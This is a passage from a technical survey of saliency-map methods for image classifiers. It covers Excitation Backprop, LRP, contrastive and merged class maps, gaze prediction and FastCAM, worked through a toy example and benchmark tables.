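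Multiplying the prior by N gives the probabilities for every unit, so the map is linear in the prior. In the toy table, the row for the mixed prior is the average of the two rows above it. A weighted blend of a hundred classes therefore needs only one backward pass, with the weights in the prior. The map isn't linear in the activations, because changing them also changes Q. As a result, the map for two pictures pasted side by side isn't simply the two separate maps put together.

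### When activations are negative

Excitation Backprop assumes that units' activations are never negative, since negative activations could produce negative probabilities, and that a higher activation means greater confidence that the unit's feature is present. Networks with ReLUs meet the first condition everywhere except at the input, where software often subtracts the average colour and leaves some pixels negative, so Zhang and colleagues stop the calculation before it reaches the pixels. They rely on earlier studies of what the units in each layer detect to support the second assumption.

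Some activation functions, such as tanh, can produce negative values but have a lower bound λ, which is −1 for tanh. Zhang and colleagues propose shifting the activations so that none is negative. Their printed formula adds λ to each activation, which is a sign error. With tanh, it would turn an activation of 0.5 into −0.5. The correct formula is a_j − λ, which gives 1.5. Wang, Kannappan and colleagues (2025), in *Extended excitation backprop with gradient weighting*, also describe the original workaround as subtracting the lower bound.

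Wang and colleagues object that even the correct shift loses information, because a strongly negative activation can be an important feature, but after the shift it is close to zero and contributes little. Their rule keeps the signs. A lower unit gets a share only when the product of its activation and its weight has the same sign as the upper unit's activation.

Wang and colleagues developed this for networks that match sketches of suspects to photographs. Such a network turns each face into a list of numbers, and two faces match if their lists are similar. Because it has no output unit for each person that the prior could select, they add a layer with two outputs. One measures how similar the sketch is to a photograph of the right person, and the other how similar it is to a photograph of somebody else.

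They also reintroduce gradients by multiplying every activation, before each step, by the gradient of a score that measures how much closer the sketch is to the right photograph than to the wrong one. An activation gets no share if its gradient has the opposite sign. The task therefore influences the map through both the starting output and the gradients at every layer.

Wang and colleagues compared this version with seven other methods, including Grad-CAM and the original Excitation Backprop, on two networks and two public datasets. In the first test, they replaced parts of the sketch with the corresponding parts of the wrong face, starting with the parts that the map ranked lowest. The better the map, the longer the network should keep recognising the right person. In the second test, they altered one facial feature until the network identified a different person, then checked whether the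 map highlighted that feature. Their version did best in most cases on both tests. Because they changed the treatment of negative activations and introduced gradients at the same time, this comparison alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Bargal (2018) extended Excitation Backprop to recurrent networks, which process a video frame by frame. A single backward pass then shows when and where the evidence for a decision appears.

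### The same rule by another route

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) methods divide an output score among the inputs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) showed that one LRP rule is the same as Excitation Backprop's. LRP divides α times a unit's relevance among the positive contributions to that unit and −β times among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves only the positive contributions, as in Excitation Backprop. LRP starts from the score rather than from a probability, so its map for one class is larger by a constant factor.

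Samek and colleagues also summarise a derivation of this rule that doesn't involve attention or winners. It considers how to reduce a unit's output to almost zero by turning down only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same fraction. In the toy network, the positive contributions to "cat" add up to 8.5 and the negative ones to −3, so the logit reaches zero when the positive inputs are about 65% lower. The cat's place accounts for 3.2 of the lost 5.5, the dog's for 0.65 and the fence's for 1.6. As fractions of the logit, these are the same 0.59, 0.12 and 0.29 as before.

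This means that, at least for one layer, the map divides up the drop in the score that would result from weakening all the supporting evidence at once and leaving the opposing evidence unchanged. The derivation is only approximate for deeper layers, because it treats a unit's relevance as its activation times a constant, when that constant also depends slightly on the activations.

Other settings keep the opposing evidence. Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1, which they say produces sharper maps and works well for many networks. If we treat the toy network's pooling and output as a single layer, this setting gives 1.18 at the cat, −0.76 at the dog and 0.59 at the fence, as fractions of the logit. The dog's value is negative, as it was in the CAM.

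*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes this whole family of methods as a game in which two players choose a path down through the network. Excitation Backprop corresponds to a game with one player, who follows only positive weights. In the full game, each negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and paths that end on the opponent's turn count against the output. A path through two negative weights counts in favour of the output, because suppressing a unit that would have lowered the output raises it.

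The game also has a temperature, which controls how strongly the players prefer the largest contributions. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary LRP rules, and lower values concentrate the probability on the dominant paths. As the temperature approaches zero, each step comes close to picking a single winner, as Selective Tuning does. This concentration isn't always an improvement. In the toy network, a temperature of 0.5 squares each contribution before normalising, which raises the fence's share for "cat" from 0.29 to 0.42. This happens because texture contributes slightly more than cat features at the first step, and most of the texture contribution comes from the fence at the next.

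In tests on real images with ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, one variant from *Playing the Network Backward* located objects better than every other method compared. Transformers need extra rules because some of their weights depend on the image. *Playing the Network Backward* fixes these weights at their values for the given image and sends the probability only through the content that the patches pass to one another. Using ordinary gradients inside the attention blocks instead lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. Dividing a fixed total among contributors therefore still works on newer networks, although this variant differs from the 2016 method in several ways.

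### The Pointing Game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Pointing Game to test whether a map can find a named object in a crowded scene. In their version, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the named kind or within 15 pixels of one. They compute the percentage of hits for each kind of object and average those percentages. The score doesn't depend on whether the map covers the whole object or whether the network would have classified the image correctly.

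Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 test images from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC (VOC07) and 40,137 images from COCO, which has 80 kinds of object. The game is trivial when one large object dominates the image, so they also report results for a difficult subset, where the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. The table gives the percentages for GoogLeNet.

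| Map | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Plain gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |

Excitation Backprop was slightly behind CAM on VOC07 and slightly ahead on COCO. It did no better than the plain gradient on VOC07. On CNN-S, an older network, it scored 73.7% on all VOC07 images, clearly below the gradient's 78.6%. These scores don't support the view that multiplying activations by positive weights is enough to make a map more selective. One of LRP's rules is identical to Excitation Backprop's, yet LRP scored low, so the two entries must differ in their settings, such as the choice of rule or the layer where the map stops.

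Gradient maps depend heavily on the layer they are taken from. The gradient maps in the table come from the pixels, while the Excitation Backprop maps come from an intermediate layer that Zhang and colleagues chose using separate images. When they took gradient maps from GoogLeNet's last convolutional block instead, the maps became meaningless. Only pooling and the output weights follow this block, so the gradient is the same throughout the pooled area, as in the toy network. The block's activations show where the object is, but the gradient does not depend on them.

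Gradients in earlier layers depend on which units above them are switched on, which varies by location. They therefore contain some bottom-up information even without being multiplied by their own layer's activations, which helps explain why the plain gradient does so well at the pixel level. Excitation Backprop uses the activations of every layer it passes through, including the one where it stops. When Zhang and colleagues tested its contrastive version at the last block, accuracy fell only slightly, and the drop was mainly due to the coarse grid there, which is just 7 positions across.

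The method did better when outlining one large object. On about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the areas where the map exceeded a threshold, and counted an error if the box's overlap with the true one was below 50%. Excitation Backprop had an error rate of 38.7%, compared with 41.6% for the plain gradient and 48.1% for CAM. Feedback, a method that changes the network and needs 10 to 50 passes per image, had an error rate of 38.8%.

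Excitation Backprop also scored highest in a test of locating phrases from image captions. Zhang and colleagues used their 18,000-tag classifier to make a map for each word in a phrase, then averaged the maps, which is equivalent to dividing the prior equally among the words. They used the averaged map to rank 500 candidate regions. With Excitation Backprop, the top region was correct for 28.5% of the phrases, compared with 24.3% for the plain gradient and 21.7% for CAM. Its accuracy fell to 15.0% for small objects.

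Small objects are difficult partly because a map for one class can include other objects that activate the same units. When Zhang and colleagues computed GoogLeNet's map for "elephant" on a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map still highlighted the zebra. Many of the units that support "elephant" also respond to the zebra, and a rule that follows only positive weights can't lower the zebra's values in the map.

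## What does contrasting one class with others add?

A map for one class can highlight objects that have little to do with it, as GoogLeNet's "elephant" map did with the zebra. Contrast can remove these objects by comparing the target's map with a map made for something else and keeping only what is stronger in the target's. Most methods subtract the second map, though some methods for multimodal models divide by a generic map instead.

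### Elephant and non-elephant

Zhang and colleagues get the second map from the same classifier. For each output unit, they define a dual unit that has the same weights with the signs reversed. The dual of an elephant unit detects "non-elephant". Features that lower the elephant score have positive weights in the dual unit, so Excitation Backprop, which passes probability only through positive weights, can trace them to the image.

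Let P₀ be the prior and P₁ the matrix of winning probabilities from the output layer to the layer below. P̄₁ is the same matrix for the dual units. The contrastive map is then

C − C̄ = P₀ · (P₁ − P̄₁) · P₂ · … · P_{n−1}

Both maps use the same lower-layer matrices, P₂ to P_{n−1}, so the method can subtract after the first step and propagate the difference once. It then sets negative values to zero.

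Cancelling happens below the first step, where channels that support "elephant" and channels that oppose it draw on the same lower units. Nothing cancels at the first step, because no weight is both positive and negative.

In the toy picture of a cat, a dog and a fence, "cat" assigns 0.47 of its probability to cat features and 0.53 to texture. "Non-cat" assigns all of its probability to dog features, because they are the only channel with a negative weight for "cat". Propagating the difference between the two gives 0.59 at the cat, −0.88 at the dog and 0.29 at the fence. Setting negative values to zero removes the dog from the map. The fence stays at 0.29 because texture has a positive weight for "cat" and so gets no probability from "non-cat".

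A CAM already contains this opposing evidence, so the dual unit can't add any. The CAM for "cat" is 5, −2 and 2.5, and its dual is −5, 2 and −2.5. Subtracting the dual gives 10, −4 and 5, which peaks in the same place. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on GoogLeNet, CAM's accuracy in the Pointing Game stayed at 61.9% on the difficult VOC07 images. A map of absolute gradients is identical to its dual, so subtraction gives zero everywhere. Deconvolution, an older method that discards negative signals much as Excitation Backprop does, improved from 49.4% to 67.7%. The dual unit thus partly repairs a loss caused by the positive-only rule.

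It also changes the balance between supporting and opposing evidence. In the toy CAM, the supporting evidence adds up to 8.5 and the opposing evidence to 3. The contrastive map gives each side a total of 1, so its values add up to zero before truncation, however strong the evidence for the class was.

### Better pointing, worse boxes

Contrast improved Excitation Backprop's Pointing Game score on every network and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tried. The table gives the percentage of hits.

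| Network and map | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S, plain | 73.7 | 52.9 | 35.0 | 27.7 |
| CNN-S, contrastive | 78.7 | 61.7 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| VGG-16, plain | 76.9 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| VGG-16, contrastive | 80.0 | 66.8 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| GoogLeNet, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| GoogLeNet, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

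The gains are largest in images where the map's peak could easily fall on another object. On GoogLeNet, the contrastive map beat CAM by 10 points on the difficult VOC07 images and by 13 on the difficult COCO images. It was the best method for 69 of COCO's 80 object categories, and did especially well on small objects such as ties and remote controls. It still failed when the network had learned to rely on a neighbouring object. For example, the map for sinks peaked on the tap, and the map for skis peaked on the ski poles.

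These results depend on the normalisation at each unit. Without it, a unit can pass on more or less than it received, and the two maps no longer balance. Removing it cut accuracy on the difficult VOC07 images from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below the score for always pointing at the centre. Computing the two maps separately and normalising each only at the end gave 58.1%, still below the plain map's 60.4%.

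Contrast was less useful for locating caption phrases in images. With contrast, the top-ranked region was correct for 26.2% of phrases, down from 28.5% with the plain map. But accuracy for small objects rose from 15.0% to 21.2%.

Contrast did the most harm in the test that requires a box around a whole object. On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 38.7% to 57.0%, even though Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold for drawing boxes separately for each method. The best threshold for the contrastive map was zero, the lowest they tried. They explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, so the box misses the rest. A map that highlights only an elephant's trunk, for example, would give a box that is too small, though it may still succeed in the Pointing Game.

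### What counts as shared?

"Non-cat" is only one possible contrast. Subtracting the map for "dog" gives a different result in the toy picture (the values come from the unrounded maps):

| Excitation Backprop map | Cat | Dog | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" alone | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| "Cat" minus "non-cat" | 0.59 | −0.88 | 0.29 |
| "Cat" minus "dog" | 0.45 | −0.42 | −0.04 |

Contrasting "cat" with "dog" also removes the fence from the map, because its texture supports both classes and so doesn't help distinguish them. Which evidence counts as shared depends on the classes being contrasted.

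Removing the fence is justified because its texture does not affect the predicted probabilities. Doubling the texture changes both class maps but raises both logits by the same 2.5. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it would still give 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog". Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that adding the same map to every class map never changes the predicted probabilities, whatever that map is. A single class map can therefore highlight a region that had no influence on which class was predicted.

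Their ContrastiveCAMs subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels anything added to both. They use HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, on networks with a linear output layer. In the toy network, "cat" minus "dog" is 8, −6 and 0. These values add up to 2, the gap between the logits, and 1/(1 + e⁻²) is 0.88, the probability of "cat". With more classes, the probability follows in the same way from the full set of differences:

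p_k = 1 / Σ_j exp(−S_kj)

where S_kj is the sum of the map for class k minus the map for class j. A place where all these differences are zero has no effect on the prediction. The proof concerns places on the last grid of a convolutional network, each of which draws on a wider region of the image.

Oh and Noh (2025) address the same ambiguity in *Beyond Softmax* without contrasting classes. They copy the output layer and train the copy to give a separate yes or no for each class, so adding the same amount to every logit would change the answers. With the copy, the share of ImageNet images with both the correct class and a correct Grad-CAM box rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for VGG-16 but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% for ResNet-50. The map also explains the copy, while the original layer still makes the prediction.

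### Choosing the rivals

A network with 1,000 classes offers many possible contrasts, and an early approach was to use all of them. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP produced almost identical maps for different classes, even ones chosen at random. Their contrastive version subtracts a second relevance map, made either by negating weights, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by dividing the target's score equally among all the other classes. It could separate zebras from elephants, but similar classes still had similar maps.

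Giving every other class an equal share of the penalty is crude, because it penalises evidence for implausible classes as much as evidence for the closest competing class. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which these penalties cancel out the relevant unit and the relevance ends up on the wrong input.

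In large classifiers, contrasting a class equally with all the others can also leave the map almost unchanged. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, changed Grad-CAM to explain the target's logit minus a summary of the other logits. They compared the maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, after scaling each map from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean of the other logits changed the map by a mean squared difference of less than 0.001, while subtracting only the highest of them changed it by 0.03 to 0.09. So hardly any salience in these maps was common to all 1,000 classes, and each class mostly shared salience with a few similar ones.

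A compromise is to weight each rival class by its softmax probability. If the target has probability p_t and a rival s has probability p_s, the derivative of p_t is p_t(1 − p_t) with respect to the target's logit and −p_t·p_s with respect to the rival's. Dividing both by p_t(1 − p_t) gives the target a weight of 1 and each rival a weight of −p_s/(1 − p_t), whose magnitude is the rival's share of the remaining probability. Most gradient-based methods therefore already produce a weighted contrast when they explain the probability instead of the logit.

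In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments of Wang and Wang, who proposed this weighting in 2022. They used a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species and selected photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They kept the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for this runner-up and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 29% to 46% with the ordinary map and to 76% with the contrastive one. Eriksson and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the contrastive map explains probability, which the test measures. In photographs with one dominant species, the two kinds of map preserved that species' share about equally well, at 98.1% and 97.9%.

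Users can also choose the rival class themselves. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains the target's logit minus γ times the logit of a similar class, where γ sets the strength of the contrast. When γ is zero, the map is ordinary Grad-CAM, and higher values narrow it to finer details. For one bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, which similar species share. Contrasting it with three of those species in turn moved the highlight to the wing, the head and the back. All three maps can be right, since each compares the bird with a different species.

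By default, Finer-CAM averages over three similar classes with γ set to 0.6. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this barely changed how quickly the target's confidence fell as pixels were removed, with scores of 0.079 for Grad-CAM and 0.076 for Finer-CAM (lower is better). Zhang, Gu and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels and subtracted the similar class's drop in confidence from the target's. This gave a larger difference for Finer-CAM (0.192) than for Grad-CAM (0.174). The second measure favours contrastive maps by design, because it rewards pixels that matter more to the target than to the similar class.

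### Removing the common direction

Williamson and colleagues remove shared evidence in a different way. Their method, CASE, doesn't subtract the rivals' gradients outright. It removes only the part of the target's gradient that lies in the same direction as theirs:

1. Use a confusion matrix from held-out images to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target.
2. Compute the gradient g of the target's logit with respect to the last layer's activations, and the average gradient r of the three rivals' logits.
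3. Remove the component of g that lies along r, which leaves g′ = g − (g · r / ‖r‖²) r.
4. Multiply g′ by the activations, sum over the channels and set negative values to zero.

Suppose the toy network also had an output for "lynx", with weights of 1, −1 and 0. The weights for "cat" are 1, −1 and 0.5, so the two classes differ only in texture. Removing the lynx direction from the cat gradient leaves 0, 0 and 0.5, so only the texture component remains.

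The result is less sensible with "dog" as the rival. The gradients for "cat" and "dog" point in largely opposite directions, so g · r is negative and step 3 adds some of the dog gradient instead of removing it. The weights become 0.22, −0.22 and 0.89, and the map is 2.7 at the cat, 1.1 at the dog and 4.4 at the fence. Texture, the one feature that both animals share, now dominates. This is less likely in practice because classes that a network often confuses are usually alike, but it can still happen.

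The opposite problem occurs when the gradients are so similar that almost nothing is left after step 3. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no cases of it.

In their overlap test, a method passes for a network if the maps for the two most likely classes typically share less than half of their top 5% of pixels. The table shows how many of the four networks each method passed for with ImageNet photographs. It also gives the average fall in the network's confidence, in percentage points, after masking the top 5% of pixels. A larger fall suggests that the map found more influential regions.

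| Method | Networks passed | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 4 | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Score-CAM | 3 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Layer-CAM | 2 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 17.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |

CASE was the only method to pass on all four networks. On DenseNet, every method passed at the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. At the final normalisation layer, where nearly all channels were active, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. Contrast seems to matter most when a layer's activity is spread over many channels that several classes use.

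Passing the overlap test doesn't show that a map is correct, because two maps of random noise would share only about 5% of their top pixels and pass easily. The masking results are needed to rule out noise, and they show no general advantage for CASE. It did significantly better than Layer-CAM and Ablation-CAM on ConvNeXt, but significantly worse than Layer-CAM and Score-CAM on VGG. (According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat it on VGG, but the figures show the reverse.) Williamson and colleagues suggest that masking regions shared by several classes can reduce confidence more than masking the regions that set one class apart. CASE is therefore better suited to explaining why a network ranked one label above another than to finding everything that supported its prediction.

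Results were similar with one, three, five or ten rival classes, so most of the benefit came from the closest rival. Each rival requires another gradient, so using fewer also reduces computation.

The choice of rivals depends on the confusion matrix, which may be unreliable when there are few held-out images or some classes are rare. The matrix also gives every photograph of a class the same three rivals, even if the network scored some other class close to the target in that photograph. Williamson and colleagues tested CASE only on convolutional networks that assign one label to each image, and compared it only with other methods in the CAM family, so it is still unknown whether it improves on contrastive LRP or the other contrastive methods.

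## Can two finished maps be merged?

Most of the methods described so far combine salience and task while they compute the map. A simpler option is to compute an activation map and a class map separately and then merge them, usually by adding or multiplying their values at each location. This works with any pair of maps, but a sum and a product mean different things.

### A sum and a product

In the toy picture of a cat, a dog and a fence, the summed activations are 6, 5 and 5. The class map for "cat" is 5, 0 and 2.5 after we set the dog's −2 to zero. Dividing each map by its total puts both on the same scale.

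| Map | Cat | Dog | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.375 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Class map for "cat" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average of the two | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Product, divided by its total | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |

Averaging gives the dog 0.16 of the map for "cat". All of that comes from the activations, because the dog counted as evidence against "cat" and is therefore zero in the class map. Multiplying keeps the dog at zero, because the product is zero wherever either map is zero. Otherwise the product stays close to the class map, because the activations hardly differ between the three places.

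Whether multiplying the maps helps depends on how reliable the class map's zeros are. If the class map marks only the cat's face and gives its body a zero, multiplying leaves the body at zero. Adding the maps restores the body, but it also restores the dog, because the activations don't distinguish a missed part of the cat from another animal.

Adding also makes the maps for different classes more alike. Half of the averaged map is the same for every class, so averaging halves the difference between the "cat" and "dog" maps everywhere. At the cat's location, the class maps differ by 0.67 and the averaged maps by 0.33, while the multiplied maps differ by 0.71.

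Averaging and multiplying both count the activations twice, because the class map already contains them. For example, doubling the texture at the fence gives the fence and the cat equal values in the class map for "cat". Averaging then favours the fence by 0.49 to 0.39, and multiplying favours it more strongly, by 0.625 to 0.375.

The result also depends on how one rescales the maps before merging them. In a sum, multiplying one map by a constant gives it more influence, while adding a constant to it leaves the ranking of places unchanged. In a product, multiplying a map by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 is common, and it turns the activations of 6, 5 and 5 into 1, 0 and 0. The product then removes the fence, even though the fence added 2.5 to the logit and its activations were only slightly weaker than the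 cat's.

### When probability theory calls for a product

There is a principled argument for multiplying, and it comes from research on human vision. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2008), in *SUN*, proposed that the visual system directs attention by estimating how likely it is that a target is present at each location. (SUN stands for "saliency using natural statistics".) Let C mean that the target is present, F the visual features at a location, and L the location itself. Bayes' rule gives

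P(C | F, L) = P(F, L | C) · P(C) / P(F, L)

The model then assumes that features and locations are independent of each other, both in general and where the target is present. The right-hand side separates into three factors:

P(C | F, L) = [1 / P(F)] · P(F | C) · P(C | L)

The factor 1 / P(F) is the bottom-up part and is large for rare features, whatever the target is. SUN takes feature frequencies from natural scenes seen in the past, whereas the standard model of salience compares a location with its surroundings in the current image. The factor P(F | C) is the top-down part and measures how typical the features are of the target. P(C | L) describes where targets tend to appear, such as cars on roads.

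Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The bottom-up part becomes −log P(F), the self-information of the features, and adding log P(F | C) gives the pointwise mutual information between the features and the target. Adding is therefore right for maps of log probabilities, and multiplying for maps of probabilities.

A made-up example shows why rarity matters. Suppose that cats cover 2% of all places in natural scenes. Stripes occur at 1% of all places and at 20% of the places on cats, while smooth surfaces occur at 50% of all places and at 60% of those on cats. A striped place then has a 40% chance of being part of a cat. A smooth place has only a 2.4% chance, even though more of a cat is smooth than striped, because smooth surfaces are also common elsewhere.

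The derivation therefore justifies a product if one map measures how rare the features are and the other measures how typical they are of the target. Attention maps from a classifier rarely meet these conditions. A classifier estimates something closer to P(C | F), the probability of the class given the features, which already includes the division by P(F). Multiplying by rarity would count it twice. In the example, stripes are 17 times as strong a sign of a cat as smooth surfaces, but double counting would make them appear more than 800 times as strong.

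Summed activations don't measure rarity either, because a common texture can activate its channel strongly. The values in a CAM are contributions to a logit, which the softmax treats as a log probability, so if anything, adding a logarithm to them would make more sense than multiplying them. Multiplying a class map by an activation map is best seen as a rule of thumb that needs support from tests.

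### Adding maps to predict gaze

*DeepFeat* adds its two maps to predict where people look. It uses a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with no further training on eye movements.

The bottom-up map comes from the outputs of 49 convolutional layers. The model shrinks each channel's output and enlarges it again to make a coarser copy. It takes the absolute difference between the original and the copy at each location, which is large where a response stands out from its surroundings. The model sums these differences across channels, scales each layer's total to the range 0 to 1, and adds the layers with equal weight. The result is much closer to salience in the vision-science sense than a plain sum of activations, because a uniformly strong response scores close to zero.

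The top-down map is the sum of the CAMs for all 1,000 classes, each weighted by the class's softmax probability. The prior is therefore the network's own prediction, and classes with low probability contribute little. In the toy network, which assigns 88% to "cat" and 12% to "dog", the weighted sum is about 4.0 at the cat, −1.3 at the dog and 2.5 at the fence. The dog has the lowest of these values, although a person viewing the picture would probably look at it as well as the cat.

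*DeepFeat* averages its bottom-up and top-down maps, then averages the result with a map that peaks at the centre of the image, because people tend to look near there. A final softmax turns the result into a probability distribution over locations. The bottom-up and top-down maps have equal weights but may not have equal influence, because the bottom-up map is a sum of 49 layers and the printed formulas don't rescale it before averaging.

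The test used MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs that 15 people viewed freely for three seconds each. The main score, AUC, measures how well a map separates the places where people looked from those where they didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A variant of AUC compares the places where people looked with randomly chosen pixels. The table also gives the map's correlation with the human gaze map and the KL divergence between the two, which is lower when they match better.

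| Map | AUC | AUC, random pixels | Correlation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.283 | 1.652 |
| Class maps | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.309 | 1.555 |
| Both | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.338 | 1.550 |
| Both, with centre bias | 0.857 | 0.835 | 0.443 | 1.412 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every score, but its AUC was only 0.006 higher than that of the activations alone. Adding the centre bias raised AUC by another 0.075 and accounted for most of the improvement on the other scores. The comparison has no row for the centre bias alone, so it doesn't show how much the two network maps contributed to the final AUC of 0.857. In a wider comparison of ten gaze models, the top four on both versions of AUC all included a centre bias.

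The paper also states that the class maps significantly outperformed the activations on all four scores, but its reported AUC is lower for the class maps (0.715) than for the activations (0.776). It takes the claimed result as a sign that most human fixations are task-driven. This interpretation would be doubtful even if the claim were correct, because the viewers had no task. A CAM also responds to conspicuous objects, which attract the eye even when no one is looking for them.

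Predicting gaze is a different goal from explaining a network. A gaze map should include an object that people looked at even if the classifier ignored it, so adding salience back can improve a gaze model. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a summed map explains the network well.

### Detail from one map, class from the other

Researchers who want to explain a classifier have mostly merged maps by multiplying them. The best-known example is Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues built because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, and a map at that scale can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" is on the cat, but not which features of the cat make it a tiger cat.

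Guided backpropagation, by contrast, produces a value for every pixel and picks out fine lines, but its maps hardly change when a different class is chosen.

Selvaraju and colleagues combine the two maps by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, then multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map at each pixel. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the product for "tiger cat" kept the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes and left out the dog. Replacing guided backpropagation with deconvolution gave similar results but introduced more artefacts.

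The veto works well here because Grad-CAM's zeros remove lines that belong to other objects. But the fine detail is less specific to the class than it looks, because Grad-CAM can't distinguish between lines within a single cell of its 14 by 14 grid. If a wire fence runs in front of the cat, the fence's edges can appear in the product alongside the cat's stripes, even if they had no effect on the score for "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues also tested these maps on people.

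### A cheaper source of detail

Guided backpropagation requires a backward pass through the whole network, which can be too slow or need too much memory on a phone or a robot. In *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) replaced guided backpropagation with a map computed from the activations alone. Their software is called FastCAM.

They wanted a statistic that is high where the activations are strong on average and also vary between channels, with a few strong peaks. For r channels with activations x₁ to x_r and mean μ, it is

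φ = (1/r) Σ_k μ · log₂(μ / x_k)

If half of the channels at a location have an activation of 1 and the other half 2, the mean is 1.5. The logarithms are log₂(1.5/1) = 0.585 and log₂(1.5/2) = −0.415, which average 0.085. Multiplying by the mean gives 0.127. Doubling the activations, to 2 and 4, doubles the result to 0.255. Activations of 2 and 3 also have a higher mean than 1 and 2, but the result is only 0.074 because the channels are more alike relative to their mean. If all the channels have the same activation, the result is zero.

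The software adds a millionth to every activation because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Channels with zero activation then have a large effect on the statistic. In the toy network, it is about 13 at the cat, 11 at the dog and 22 at the fence, where two of the three channels are zero. With hundreds of channels, each has a smaller effect, but the statistic is still higher at a location with a single strong texture.

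Mundhenk and colleagues call the statistic SMOE Scale, for "saliency map order equivalent". They derived it from an estimate of the scale of a gamma distribution, which normally requires repeated calculations. They left out the steps that they argue don't change how the map ranks the pixels. However, the equivalence isn't exact. The full estimate is the mean multiplied by another quantity, which they replaced with a simpler one that rises whenever the original does. This substitution can reverse the order of two locations with different means.

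The statistic still did well in practice. Mundhenk and colleagues compared it with eight others on ImageNet, photographs of scenes and aerial images of cars. On a scale where a random map scores zero, it averaged 1.40, against 1.36 for the standard deviation of the activations and 1.11 for their mean. Most of its advantage was in the early layers. So a plain sum of activations, the simplest bottom-up map, was one of the weaker choices.

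To make the full map, FastCAM computes the statistic at five points in the network, each just before the grid shrinks. In a ResNet-50, these grids range from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7. FastCAM passes each map through the cumulative normal distribution to scale its values to between 0 and 1. It then enlarges the maps to the size of the image and takes a weighted average. The weights reflect how well each layer did in the earlier comparison, so the last layer counts four times as much as the first.

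The activation map needs only the ordinary forward pass and adds 0.3% to 1.0% to that pass's computation, while a full backward pass adds at least 100%. But the activation map has no class information, so Mundhenk and colleagues multiply it at each pixel by a Grad-CAM++ map, which needs gradients for the last few layers. The 0.3% to 1.0% figure doesn't include that step.

They also propose a "non-class" map, which multiplies the activation map by 1 minus the class map. It should show what the network responded to but didn't use for the class decision. In the toy network, scaling the class map for "cat" to a maximum of 1 gives 1 at the cat, 0 at the dog and 0.5 at the fence. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0, 1 and 0.5, and multiplying by the summed activations gives a non-class map of 0, 5 and 2.5.

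The dog ranks first in this map even though it affected the decision by lowering the logit for "cat" by 2. A class map without its negative values assigns zero both to places that counted against the class and to places that had no effect. The non-class map therefore mixes ignored objects with opposing evidence. Separating them would require a map that keeps its negative values.

### The retraining test

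Mundhenk and colleagues used a test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to compare the maps. The test ranks the pixels of every image by a map, blanks out the highest-ranked ones, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, accuracy should fall sharply. A companion test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and blanks out the rest, and accuracy should then stay high.

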